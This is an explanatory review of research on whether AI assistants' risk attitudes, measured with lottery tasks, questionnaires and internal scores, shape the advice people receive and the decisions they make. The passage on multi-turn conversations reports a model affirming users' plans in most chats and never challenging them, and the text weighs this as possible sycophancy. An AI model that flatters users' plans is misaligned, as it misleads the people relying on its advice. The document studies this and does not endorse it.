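# Do AI assistants' risk attitudes transfer to the people they advise?

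## What would it mean for an adviser's risk attitude to transfer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Many people now ask them for advice about money, work and health. Some assistants recommend more risk than others, and it is not yet known how much this difference affects the decisions of the people they advise.

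*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) includes a dilemma written by a real person who is thinking of starting a new career, alongside two replies from language models. The change would mean paying for training and starting again at the bottom, and if it failed, the person and their wife would have lost the time and money. One reply recommends pursuing the new career "without hesitation" because life is too short to stay stuck. The other advises against committing yet and suggests treating the change as "a controlled experiment". In the study's comparisons, the bold replies came from xAI's Grok 4.20 and the cautious ones from OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra.

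Now suppose that the same person asks two assistants how much of their savings to hold in shares, with the rest in cash. One recommends 70% and the other 40%. Someone who asked only one of them would have little reason to think of its answer as bold or cautious.

Estimates of how many people ask such questions vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. Gallup surveyed 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (2026). Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that three-quarters had sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those had asked an AI tool. That makes 13 or 14% of all adults. *AI Financial Advice*, by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), cites industry surveys that put the share above half in both the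 US and the UK. The British figure, 56%, comes from Lloyds Banking Group and includes budgeting and general financial education. Credit Connect's *Over 28m use AI to manage their money* (2025) reported that only 37% of those users asked about investments, which is about one UK adult in five. The American figure is hard to reconcile with Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), because nearly every chatbot user would have to be asking about money.

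People also seek guidance on health and careers more often than on money. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with Claude and found that roughly 6% involved requests for personal guidance. Of these, 27% concerned health, 26% careers and 11% personal finance.

### Risk attitude and the certainty equivalent

A *risk attitude* is how willing a person or a model is to accept a chance of a worse outcome for a chance of a better one. *Risk-taking* is how much risk a person's actual choice carries. The two can easily differ. For example, an employee whose pension is invested in the employer's shares takes a lot of risk, perhaps without wanting to.

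Economists measure risk attitude with the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that someone values as much as a given gamble. For example, a gamble that pays $20 with 50% probability and otherwise nothing has an expected value, or average payout over many plays, of 0.5 × $20 = $10. Someone who is indifferent between this gamble and a sure $8 has a certainty equivalent of $8. That person is risk-averse, because they would give up $2 of expected value to avoid the risk. A risk-neutral person's certainty equivalent would be $10, and a risk-seeking person's would be higher.

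Researchers usually infer the number from a *lottery task*, a series of choices between gambles and sure payments. In a common version, the gamble stays fixed while the sure payment rises from $0 to $20 in $1 steps. The point at which a person switches to the sure payment gives a range for the certainty equivalent. Someone who takes the gamble over $7 but prefers a sure $9 values the gamble at between $7 and $9. For their smaller lotteries, Fish and colleagues subtract the expected value from the certainty equivalent and divide by the prize to make gambles of different sizes comparable. With a certainty equivalent of $8, the midpoint of the range, an expected value of $10 and a prize of $20, the person in the example would score ($8 − $10) / $20 = −0.1, where a negative number means risk aversion.

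Language models can take the same test. Fish and colleagues phrase it as a request for advice, in which a user asks which of two ways to receive money they should choose. The model has nothing at stake, so "attitude" here means a pattern in its answers and implies nothing about whether it fears a loss. Experiments are needed to show how consistent that pattern is across tasks.

### Beliefs about the odds, and confidence in them

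A certainty equivalent reveals a person's risk attitude only if everyone agrees on the odds. In a lottery task, the experimenter states the odds. But suppose the person who would settle for $8 privately thinks the chance of winning is only 40%. They would then value the gamble at 0.4 × $20 = $8 on average, which is exactly what a risk-neutral person would accept, so the same answer would no longer show caution.

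Nobody states the odds in advice about jobs and savings, so an assistant that recommends 70% in shares may put less weight on losses or may forecast higher returns. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. They gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, hospital triage and investment. Each participant first rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action, and the researchers inferred risk attitude from how the actions related to the ratings. They argue that ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish a model that misjudges risk from one that prefers it. Their method can, assuming that a model bases its action on the rating it reports, which is not guaranteed.

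If the assistants differ because one of them overestimates returns, better data should bring them together. But if they differ in their attitude to risk, they will still disagree even after they agree on every forecast.

Confidence is separate from both risk attitude and probability estimates. Two advisers may both put the chance of a successful career change at 50%, one after studying hundreds of cases and the other as a guess. The one who guessed should be much more willing to revise the estimate. Confidence also shows in how firmly advice is worded, and firm wording is easy to mistake for a willingness to take risks. For example, Anthropic says Claude should avoid agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". That advice is risky, but Anthropic's objection is that it gives an overly sure verdict on a one-sided account. An assistant could be just as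 overconfident in telling someone to stay in their job.

### From the model's attitude to the user's decision

A model's risk attitude affects what a person does only if it shapes the model's advice, the person gives that advice some weight, and the advice changes their decision. Any of these steps can fail.

A model might choose cautiously in lottery tasks and still give unremarkable advice about careers. Some evidence exists on a related question, whether a model's opinions show in its advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) made six models commit to a position on questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The models could argue either side with almost no trace of their own position. When asked for advice, all six leaned towards their own position, though by very different amounts. An opinion about student debt is not a risk attitude, so this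 is only an analogy, but it suggests that a model that can set a leaning aside may not do so when someone wants advice.

Advice can also differ for reasons other than risk attitude. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the same table of eleven pension products. GPT-4 Turbo produced an aggressive portfolio with a lot of money in a few high-return, high-risk products, while GPT-4o produced a more conservative and diversified one. The identical inputs rule out a difference in information but not in forecasts, since two advisers can forecast different returns from the same past data.

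*Weight on advice* measures how far a user moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it outright. The measure comes from *judge-adviser experiments*, in which people decide, receive advice and may then revise their decision. They typically move towards the advice but favour their own first judgement. Stated trust is a different measure. Kemp reports that no more than three in ten US adults in the Gallup survey had even some confidence in AI's expertise with money, but a person can doubt an adviser in general and still shift their answer by a few percentage points when they see a specific number.

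The decision itself is the hardest part to observe. Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the users would otherwise have asked. A survey comparing the users of different assistants would not help much either, because if users of a bold assistant held more shares, the reason might be that bold people prefer bold assistants. Measuring transfer requires comparing what the same person would do after hearing each assistant's answer. Nobody can observe both decisions, so the most useful studies assign people to advice at random, as Choi and colleagues did.

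### How a gap in advice becomes a gap in choices

The definition of weight on advice turns directly into a formula:

final choice = first choice + weight × (advice − first choice)

Suppose the saver in the opening example had planned to hold 50% in shares and gives any advice a weight of 0.4, a number chosen for illustration. After the recommendation of 70%, the saver ends at 50 + 0.4 × (70 − 50) = 58%. After the recommendation of 40%, the saver ends at 50 + 0.4 × (40 − 50) = 46%. The 30-point gap in advice has become a 12-point gap in choices. On savings of $100,000, a 30% fall in share prices would cost the saver $17,400 after the first recommendation and $13,800 after the second.

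The *pass-through* is the share of the gap in advice that remains in the final decisions, here 12/30, or 0.4. It equals the weight the saver gives the advice, because the saver's first choice cancels when one final choice is subtracted from the other. The first choice therefore doesn't affect the gap, but it has a large effect on which way the saver moves. Someone who had planned to hold 80% in shares would end at 76% after the bold advice and 64% after the cautious advice. The gap is still 12 points, but even the bold assistant has made this person more cautious. A study that only compared people before and after a conversation with one assistant could easily miss the effect or get its sign wrong.

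Pass-through and weight can differ when people give the two pieces of advice different weights. If the saver who started at 50% found 70% slightly too high and gave it a weight of only 0.2, while still giving 0.4 to the cautious advice of 40%, the final choices would be 54% and 46%. The gap between them would be 8 points, a little over a quarter of the 30-point gap between the two pieces of advice.

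A person either resigns or stays, so the effect has to appear in how often people resign. If 30 out of 100 people in the same position would resign after the bold reply and 22 after the cautious one, the choice of reply changes the decision of at least eight of them, even though most would do the same either way.

### Changed choices, changed attitudes and corrected mistakes

If the saver moves from 50% to 58%, and the model's risk attitude produced the advice, then that attitude has transferred. Transfer requires only this change in choice, so the saver may be no more willing to take risks in general than before.

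One could test whether the saver's own attitude has changed by repeating the lottery task some weeks later without the assistant. If the sure amount that matches the $20 gamble has risen from $8 to $9, the saver's attitude has shifted, which may well affect other decisions, such as how much insurance to buy. A portfolio that stays at 58% for years is much weaker evidence. People tend to leave retirement savings wherever they first put them, as Choi and colleagues note from earlier research, so the allocation may last only because nobody has looked at it again.

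The saver may also have corrected a mistake about the odds. Someone who believes that shares lose money in most decades will hold few of them, and an assistant that corrects this belief should lead them to hold more without changing their attitude to risk. The lottery task would still give $8, because it states the odds. Some pension savers in Choi and colleagues' experiment made a related mistake, believing that their first portfolio was better than the recommended one. They revised as much as other participants did, but directed less of the revision towards the recommendation. If the assistant had talked them out of that belief, their portfolios might have ended closer to its advice, and anyone who saw only the portfolios could have mistaken the corrected error for a change in risk attitude.

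## Do language models have risk attitudes of their own?

Researchers look for risk attitudes in language models with tests that economists built for people, such as the lottery task, which needs almost no changes. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) offered two small models a gamble that pays $200 with 30% probability and $100 otherwise. The models had to accept or reject each of seven sure amounts, from $200 down to $100, in place of the gamble. If a model accepts $125.99 and everything above it but rejects $112.25, its certainty equivalent is about $119, taking the midpoint of those two amounts. That is $11 below the gamble's expected value of $130. A risk-neutral model would accept $141.42 but reject $125.99.

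In a well-known variant by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, a second gamble replaces the sure payment. The odds of the larger prize rise from row to row in both gambles, and at some point the person switches to the riskier one.

Investment questions ask for an amount instead of a series of choices. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models several tests and repeated each test 100 times. In the *stake question*, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the bet. Each dollar bet gains 0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1 = 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral chooser would bet all $10. The *gamble menu* has six options, from a certain payoff of 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. The *fund question* asks how to split money between a stock index fund and a Treasury bond, given the average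 return and volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of each.

Questionnaires are a simpler method. Ouyang and colleagues asked the models to rate their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had a model rate the riskiness of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses. These ratings measure how much risk the model perceives, which is different from its willingness to take risks.

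### Reading risk aversion from a model's internal scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it scores every possible next token, and a higher score makes a token more likely to be written. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used these scores to measure preferences. They described two portfolios, A and B, by expected return and volatility, and told the model to answer with one letter. The gap between the scores for "A" and "B" shows how strongly the model favours one portfolio, which a person's single choice would not reveal.

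To turn the gaps into a risk attitude, they assumed that a model values each portfolio by the formula

value = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the volatility, both in percent. The number β measures risk aversion. If it is zero, only the return counts, and the larger it is, the more return the model requires for extra risk. They regressed the score gap on the difference in μ and the difference in μ² + σ² across hundreds of pairs. Dividing the second slope by the first and reversing the sign gives β.

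This worked for seven open-weight models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic do not expose the scores, and Google exposes them only in part. For five models from these companies, Buchanan and Foster instead asked each question repeatedly and estimated β from how often the model answered A.

All twelve models were risk-averse. Estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B), both of which have eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. According to the formula, a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a volatility of 30% is as good as a sure return of about 9% for Qwen and about 0.1% for Ministral. These sure returns, called certainty equivalents, extrapolate a little from the study, because a sure return has no volatility and every portfolio tested had at least 10%. The two models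 would also differ on a choice within the study's range. If the alternative were a portfolio with a 6% return and 10% volatility, Qwen would keep the riskier portfolio and Ministral would switch.

In the main experiment, none of the models reasoned before answering. When four of the open-weight models wrote out their reasoning first, two of their estimates rose and two fell, each by between a quarter and a half, but all four models remained risk-averse.

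Buchanan and Foster also checked whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. Preferences were rarely circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), although Claude 4.5 Haiku failed this test in 14% of eligible cases. The models did much worse on tests of whether irrelevant details affected their preferences. When both labels referred to the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the strength of every model's preference between the original two.

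Buchanan and Foster's appendix suggests that the label bias can change which portfolio a model picks when the options differ, though they consider the bias harmless because it makes no difference which of two identical portfolios a model picks. When they swapped the order of the options, the seven open-weight models stuck with the same position, and so picked a different portfolio, in 14% of choices that traded return against risk and in 42% of those designed to be near ties. A user who lists shares before bonds could therefore get a different answer from one who lists bonds first.

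Wording had an even larger effect on some models. Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) had a β of 0.0091 when the question used full sentences and 0.00015 when it used a compact list. That is a sixtyfold change, whereas the most and least risk-averse of the twelve models differ by a factor of four. Ministral was the most risk-averse model with the original wording but slightly less risk-averse than Google's Gemma 4 (31B) with either of two alternative wordings. Gemma 4 barely changed. For Llama and Ministral, β therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

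### One attitude or several?

Ouyang and colleagues were more confident. They studied 50 models, all from January 2025 or earlier, and concluded that each has a stable "risk persona". Much of their evidence comes from repeating the investment questions with 10 and 100 times as much money. On the fund question, models' ranks at the original stakes explained 73% of the variation in ranks at 10 times the stakes and 95% at 100 times. On the other two tests, the figures were between 45% and 64%.

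This is a narrow kind of stability, because the questions differ only in the size of the numbers. Their average results for different tests look much less like one persona:

| Model | Self-rated willingness (0–10) | Stake question ($0–10) | Gamble menu (1 = safest, 6 = riskiest) | Fund question (0–10 in shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.30 | 9.56 | 2.71 | 6.87 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 6.44 | 0.00 | 2.91 | 6.97 |
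| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 3.39 | 2.73 | 6.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.00 | 4.74 | 4.90 | 6.91 |
| o1-preview | 7.10 | 4.10 | 3.54 | 6.54 |

Gemma 2 bet nothing on the stake question but put about 70% of its money in the stock fund. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet almost everything on the stake question but chose one of the safer options from the gamble menu. The five models span nearly the whole range on the stake question but hardly differ on the fund question, which is the closest of the four to what a user might ask. The full set of 50 models varies more on the fund question, from 1.93 to 9.00. At least one entry in the full table looks like a copying error, since two Llama models of different sizes have identical means and standard deviations on three tests.

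Models that called themselves risk-loving more often, or risk-averse less often, tended to take more risk, though on most tests only one of the two labels was clearly related to their choices.

The best evidence for a lasting attitude may be that two groups using different questions ranked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the same order. GPT-4o was more cautious on all four of Ouyang and colleagues' tests in the table, and Buchanan and Foster estimated a higher β for it, 0.007 against 0.004 for GPT-4o mini. With only one pair of models, the agreement could be luck, but it would be hard to explain if the answers were pure noise.

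Both studies find that models' choices are orderly within one format but change greatly between formats. Models could still have risk attitudes, because people are also inconsistent across areas of life, as Buchanan and Foster note. Someone may insure their phone and ride a motorcycle. But a model's score on one test is a poor guide to its behaviour on another, and the word "persona" suggests more consistency than the data support.

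### Do models simply do the arithmetic?

The textbook way to decide on a gamble with stated odds is to calculate the expected value of each option and choose the highest. Perhaps a model that does this is only solving an exercise and has no risk attitude to measure.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, provide the most direct evidence. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether they asked for an explanation. Some versions stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past outcomes from which to work out the odds.

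The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, behaved much like someone who always chooses the option with the higher expected value. The correlation with that strategy was between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. For people it was only 0.14, largely because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

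The order of the options, and whether they involved gains or losses, also affected conversational models' choices more than people's. Conversational models changed their choices a great deal when they were given past outcomes instead of stated odds. The leading reasoning models changed only moderately, but smaller open-weight ones often changed a lot. This matters for financial advice, where the evidence about shares is a record of past returns.

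A detail in Ouyang and colleagues' results also fits the arithmetic explanation. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, bet $4.10 on average in the stake question, with a standard deviation of $4.85. That is close to the maximum possible for that average if bets stay between $0 and $10, so the model must have bet almost everything or almost nothing nearly every time. The question's wording may explain why. If "win two and a half times the amount" means a profit on top of the original bet, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average and the model should bet everything. If it means the total paid back, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average and the model should bet nothing. A model that switched between the two readings could do the arithmetic correctly every time and still appear moderately risk-averse in its average bet.

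The same model put about 65% of its money in the stock fund, and its answers varied little. A risk-neutral investor would have put everything in the fund, since its average return was 9.08% a year against 4.25% for the bond. So o1-preview seems to have used calculation to decide on the small gamble but not on the investment. The twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study also gave up expected return to reduce volatility, although none of them was a reasoning model.

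The objection therefore holds for reasoning models and small gambles with stated odds. Even there, following expected value can be a sensible risk attitude, because someone with $100,000 in savings has little reason to be cautious about $20. The objection gives reason to doubt that such a test can predict what the model would recommend for a pension, a question that Fish and colleagues tested on 54 models. It does not show that models lack a risk attitude when more is at stake or the right answer is less obvious.

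### Where the attitudes may come from

These risk attitudes may come from the models' training text. A fund allocation of 65 or 70% resembles the conventional advice to hold a mix of shares and bonds, and a model could repeat that advice without weighing any risk. This is a guess, and none of the experiments above isolates it.

Researchers have studied later stages of training more closely. The best-known claim is that teaching a model to be harmless, helpful and honest makes it more risk-averse. Ouyang and colleagues reported this in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, a 2024 paper that was an earlier version of their study. They trained Mistral 7B on a set of 178 questions with good and bad replies, keeping a quarter for validation. One question asked for help making a bomb, and the good reply was a refusal. After the training, the model's average bet on the stake question fell from $5.65 to $1.05,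 and its score on the fund question fell from 5.84 to 3.49.

The parts of that training had different effects. Training for helpfulness alone raised the fund score to 6.92 and the self-rated willingness to take risks from 6.28 to 7.02. Some of the apparent caution may be a loss of responsiveness. With $100 or $1,000 available, the fully trained model never bet anything. Its accuracy on a test of recognising sentiment also fell from 70% to 17%, a drop that greater caution would be unlikely to cause.

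Ouyang and colleagues repeated the training on four other models and estimated that a 10% increase in ethics scores lowers risk-taking by 2 to 8%. They ran 500 trials per model but trained only five models, and GPT-4o hardly changed. In their wider sample, an outside ranking of model safety explained only about 9% of the variation in risk rankings on the self-rating and fund questions.

Ge and colleagues later compared open-weight models at successive stages of training. They found no systematic effect of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training for mathematical reasoning made the clearest difference. The general version of Qwen 2.5 (7B) behaved like the other conversational models, while its mathematical version came much closer to maximising expected value. Ge and colleagues suspect that this difference begins when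 developers first train a model on worked examples. Their study used different training data and did not measure ethics, so it does not refute the earlier result, but it gives reason to doubt that training a model to behave well generally makes it more cautious.

### Changing a model's attitude on purpose

The simplest way to change a model's choices is to tell it what risk attitude to have. When Ouyang and colleagues told the original Mistral model that it was risk-loving, it bet $8.76 of its $10, and when they told it that it was risk-averse, it bet $1.78. The version trained for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty bet nothing under either instruction. They interpret this as caution that prompts cannot override, but that version also picked the second-safest option from the gamble menu every time, whatever the instruction, which looks more like a fixed answer than a strong risk attitude.

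A subtler way to influence a model's choices is to describe a person instead of naming a risk attitude. Liu and colleagues gave their two models 400 short biographies and asked them to answer as each person. When dividing $10 between a stock fund and Treasury notes, Llama 3 (8B) put an average of $6.33 in the stock fund when answering as men and $5.11 when answering as women. It put in $6.51 for people in their twenties and $4.31 for those in their fifties. In the lottery task, its estimated risk attitude was almost identical for every group. One reason may be that the lottery prompt stated the gamble's expected value, which gave the model an obvious number to compare with each sure amount. A user's biography can therefore affect a model's investment choices even when a lottery task shows almost no change.

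Zhu and colleagues altered Gemma 2 (9B)'s activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. First, they had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles, each time keeping the chosen gamble and replacing the other, so that the kinds of gamble it preferred turned up more often. Then they found the combination of activations that best predicted these preferences. Adding this combination to the model's activations while it answered new questions, a technique called *steering*, made it choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

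Steering also changed how risky the model rated everyday activities and how it wrote about them. When asked to complete a sentence about riding a motorcycle, it called this "a very exhilarating experience" after steering towards risk and "not for everyone" after steering away from it. So a pattern learned from gambles can influence language unrelated to money. The pattern may not be a risk attitude, though, because steering towards risk also lowered the model's risk ratings, which alone could explain the bolder choices. The most effective layer to steer also differed between choices and ratings, so they may not depend on a single internal representation.

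Buchanan and Foster made a permanent change to Llama 3.1 (8B) by fine-tuning it, or training it further. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the score gap that a chosen β implies and trained the model to match it. They added training examples to discourage the model from favouring a label or reacting to an irrelevant third option. On portfolio pairs it had not seen in training, the model's β was 0.000087 when the target was 0.0001, and 0.00456 when the target was 0.0045. The model also became almost indifferent to labels.

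Both targets were below the original model's 0.0091, so the experiment showed that training can make a model less risk-averse but did not test whether it can make one more risk-averse. The model also only chose between portfolios by answering with a single letter. If the change carried over to written advice, researchers could build two advisers that differ in little except their risk attitude and compare what happens to the people who consult them.

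## Does a model's risk attitude show in its advice?

Fish and colleagues tested whether a model's risk attitude predicts the advice it gives. They gave the same models questionnaires, lottery tasks, and dilemmas written by real people. A model's questionnaire score predicted how risky its written advice was, but its lottery score did not.

The researchers began with 54 models that six companies released between January 2025 and July 2026. The main analysis included only the 29 that correctly answered at least 95% of a set of economics questions about risk and gave fairly consistent answers to repeated questions. The findings therefore apply to models with reasonably stable behaviour. More capable models tended to be more stable, so current assistants are more likely to qualify than old or small ones.

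The main questionnaire, a standard one in psychology, lists 30 activities, including skydiving, having an affair and moving to a city far from one's family. The model rates from 1 to 7 how likely it would be to do each one, and its score is the average rating. GPT 5.6 Terra wrote that it cannot take classes but still gave skydiving a 3, while Grok 4.20 gave it a 6. The lottery tasks came in two versions, one with prizes of $10 and the other with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion.

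The study also involved 547 people. Of these, 254 each wrote two dilemmas from their own lives, and every model answered each of the 508 dilemmas three times. The other 293 each wrote replies to four of the dilemmas. Both groups also completed the questionnaire and the $10 lottery task, with a 10% chance of a bonus that depended on their choices.

### Scoring advice by comparing pairs

Written advice has no obvious unit of risk. Most people would agree that "pursue it without hesitation" is riskier than "don't commit yet", but they could not say by how much. Fish and colleagues therefore used another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to compare pairs of replies to the same dilemma and judge which gave riskier advice, or whether they were about the same.

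The researchers turned these verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which resembles the rating system for chess players. They chose the scores that best fit this formula:

chance that A's advice is riskier than B's = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of giving the riskier advice. Only differences between scores matter, so the average can be set to zero. On the 508 dilemmas, the scores ran from −0.74 for GPT 5.6 Sol to 0.65 for GPT-4.1. Under the formula, GPT-4.1's advice would be riskier than GPT 5.6 Sol's about 80% of the time, ignoring ties. OpenAI made both models, so you can't tell much about how bold an assistant is from the company that made it. xAI's models also differ, with Grok 4.20 scoring 0.53 and Grok 4.3 scoring −0.23.

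The judge was fairly unreliable on any single pair. The people who wrote the dilemmas also compared pairs of replies from Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.6 Terra, and the judge agreed with them 66% of the time. Random verdicts would have agreed 39% of the time. Much of this noise should average out over thousands of comparisons. The dilemma writers picked Grok's reply as the riskier one about four times as often as GPT's, which is close to the ratio of about three to one that the two models' scores imply.

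A model might also seem bold only because it writes forcefully. To check this, the researchers reduced each reply to the option it favoured, such as quitting a job or keeping it, and scored the models again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the old one, so most of the difference between models is in what they recommend.

### Why questionnaires predicted the advice and lotteries did not

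The model scores listed by Fish and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.39 between the questionnaire and the riskiness of the written advice. This is unlikely to be chance, but the questionnaire accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models in how risky their advice is. GPT-4.1, for example, gave the riskiest advice despite a below-average questionnaire score. For the lotteries with large prizes, the correlation is in the wrong direction, at about −0.2, but with 29 models that could easily be chance.

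The $10 lotteries were unlikely to predict the models' advice. Fourteen of the 29 models got exactly the score of someone who always picks the higher expected value, so their scores cannot explain why their advice differs. With larger prizes, the models' scores varied more, but they ranked the models in a different order from their advice.

Claude Opus 5 shows the mismatch clearly. It gave whitewater rafting at high water a 5 out of 7, and its advice was bolder than average. Yet it preferred a sure $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's questionnaire score reflects openness to new experiences and its lottery score reflects caution about money. This is plausible, but if so, the questionnaire's financial questions should agree with the lotteries. When Fish and colleagues checked, those questions disagreed with the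 lotteries in much the same way as the full questionnaire did.

The link between models' questionnaire answers and their advice remained when the researchers changed the wording of the prompts. It also roughly held for five models released after the main data was collected. But it depended on how much the models reasoned before answering, and at the lowest reasoning setting the researchers could no longer detect a link with written advice. An assistant that replies instantly may therefore be harder to predict than one that reasons first.

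People's questionnaire scores did not predict the advice they wrote for strangers. People may set their own risk attitude aside when they advise someone else, but a link as weak as the one in models would also have been hard to detect. Each person wrote only four replies, while each model wrote more than 1,500, so the people's advice scores were much noisier.

### Does the advice adapt to the person asking?

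A good adviser would recommend more risk to a client who is comfortable with it and can absorb the possible losses. *Tailoring* means fitting advice to a user's goals, circumstances and risk attitude. It is easy to confuse with *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear, because someone comfortable with risk may hope for the same risky advice that suits them.

Fish and colleagues looked for sycophancy by asking whether the dilemma writer's own questionnaire score predicted the advice. They labelled each of 44,196 replies 1 if it recommended the riskier option and 0 if it recommended the safer one, and then fitted this equation:

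chance of the riskier recommendation = constant + 0.051 × model's score + 0.032 × user's score

Each extra point on the model's questionnaire score raised the chance of a risky recommendation by 5.1 percentage points (standard error 2.3). Each extra point on the user's score raised that chance by 3.2 percentage points (standard error 2.4). The second effect is not statistically different from zero, and the researchers report detecting no influence of the user's attitude.

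This result does not rule out an influence of the user's attitude. The 95% confidence interval for the user's effect runs from about −1.5 to 7.9 points, which includes both zero and an effect larger than the model's. Users also differ from each other more than models do. The standard deviation of the questionnaire score was 0.72 among people and 0.31 among models. If both estimates are taken at face value, a difference of one standard deviation between users would change the chance of a risky recommendation by 2.3 points, compared with 1.6 points for a difference of one standard deviation between models.

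The models also had little information about the user, because they saw only a short description of a dilemma and not the user's questionnaire. A model that would readily adapt its advice to a user who wrote "I can't stand losing money" would show no effect here if users didn't write such things.

The user's questionnaire score is also a weak measure of what they wanted to hear. The dilemma writers rated which of the two replies they preferred, and their scores explained less than 2% of the variation in these ratings. Someone who likes skydiving may still hope to be told to keep their job. So the test could miss a model that is quite sycophantic about the particular decision.

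Models respond strongly when the prompt states the user's risk attitude. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 invented clients and asked them to choose one of three portfolios for each. The profiles listed nine attributes, including age, income, goal, time horizon and risk tolerance. Stated risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the largest effects on all three models' choices. In parts of the data, every client described as "conservative" got the safest portfolio.

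Real users fall between these two extremes. Choukhmane and colleagues asked about 1,000 US adults to write the prompts they would send to an assistant, and 40% of the requests for investment advice contained words about risk. The share may be lower in ordinary use, because the instructions told people to ask how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options.

### Does conversation wash out a model's attitude?

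Each piece of advice so far answered a single message. In a longer conversation, users can explain themselves and push back, and the model may shift towards their views.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that a model's advice differed from its own choice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 runs. In the live chats, its average suggestion was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9.

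These averages cover only the chats in which the adviser named an amount, which were 64% of chats with the model and 33% of chats with a person. The drop from £97 is still large. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model came to resemble human advisers by accommodating the user's perspective. The model explicitly or implicitly affirmed the user's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged the user outright.

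The drop could be sycophancy, but it could also be good advice. The direct question doesn't involve anyone with expenses to cover. If a user mentions being short of money, a sensible adviser would suggest giving less than everything. The averages can't separate the effect of information about the user from the effect of sycophancy.

Average donations were £25.8 after talking to the model, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without any advice. The differences were not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that people ignore advice. The model and the human advisers suggested nearly the same amount, so the two advised groups would have donated about the same even if everyone had followed the advice exactly.

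It is unclear from the experiment how much of this applies to risk. Someone dividing a prize with a charity is deciding how generous to be, and knows exactly where the money will go under each option. A model might readily defer to a user on how generous to be but not on whether to put a pension into a single company's shares, since the user's wishes don't make those shares any safer. It might also defer on both.

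It also tested only one model, so it can't show whether differences between models persist during a conversation, which is what matters to users. Suppose a saver plans to hold 50% in shares, and two assistants would ideally recommend 80% and 30%. If each moves 60% of the way towards the saver's plan during the conversation, they end up recommending 62% and 42%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 20, and it would disappear only if both assistants moved all the way to 50%. To measure this, researchers would need to test at least two models with different risk attitudes in live conversations about the same risky decision.

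### Are assistants more cautious than professional advisers?

Financial advice is easier to compare because a portfolio's risk can be measured. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, with 190 professional advisers from private banks in Western Europe. The models and advisers were given the same ten client profiles and recommended one of seven portfolios, numbered from 1 (the safest) to 7 (the riskiest). Under the researchers' assumptions, choosing a portfolio one step safer lowers the client's expected return by about one percentage point a year.

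The professionals' average recommendation was 3.68. The models answered under two conditions. In one, the prompt contained only the client's details. In the other, it also told the model to act as one of the 190 advisers and described that person's age, experience and own investments. The table shows how far each model's average was from the professionals', in steps on the seven-step scale:

| Model | Client's details only | With the adviser's profile added |
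|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | −0.19 | −0.87 |
| Gemini (2 Flash-Lite) | −1.15 | −0.67 |

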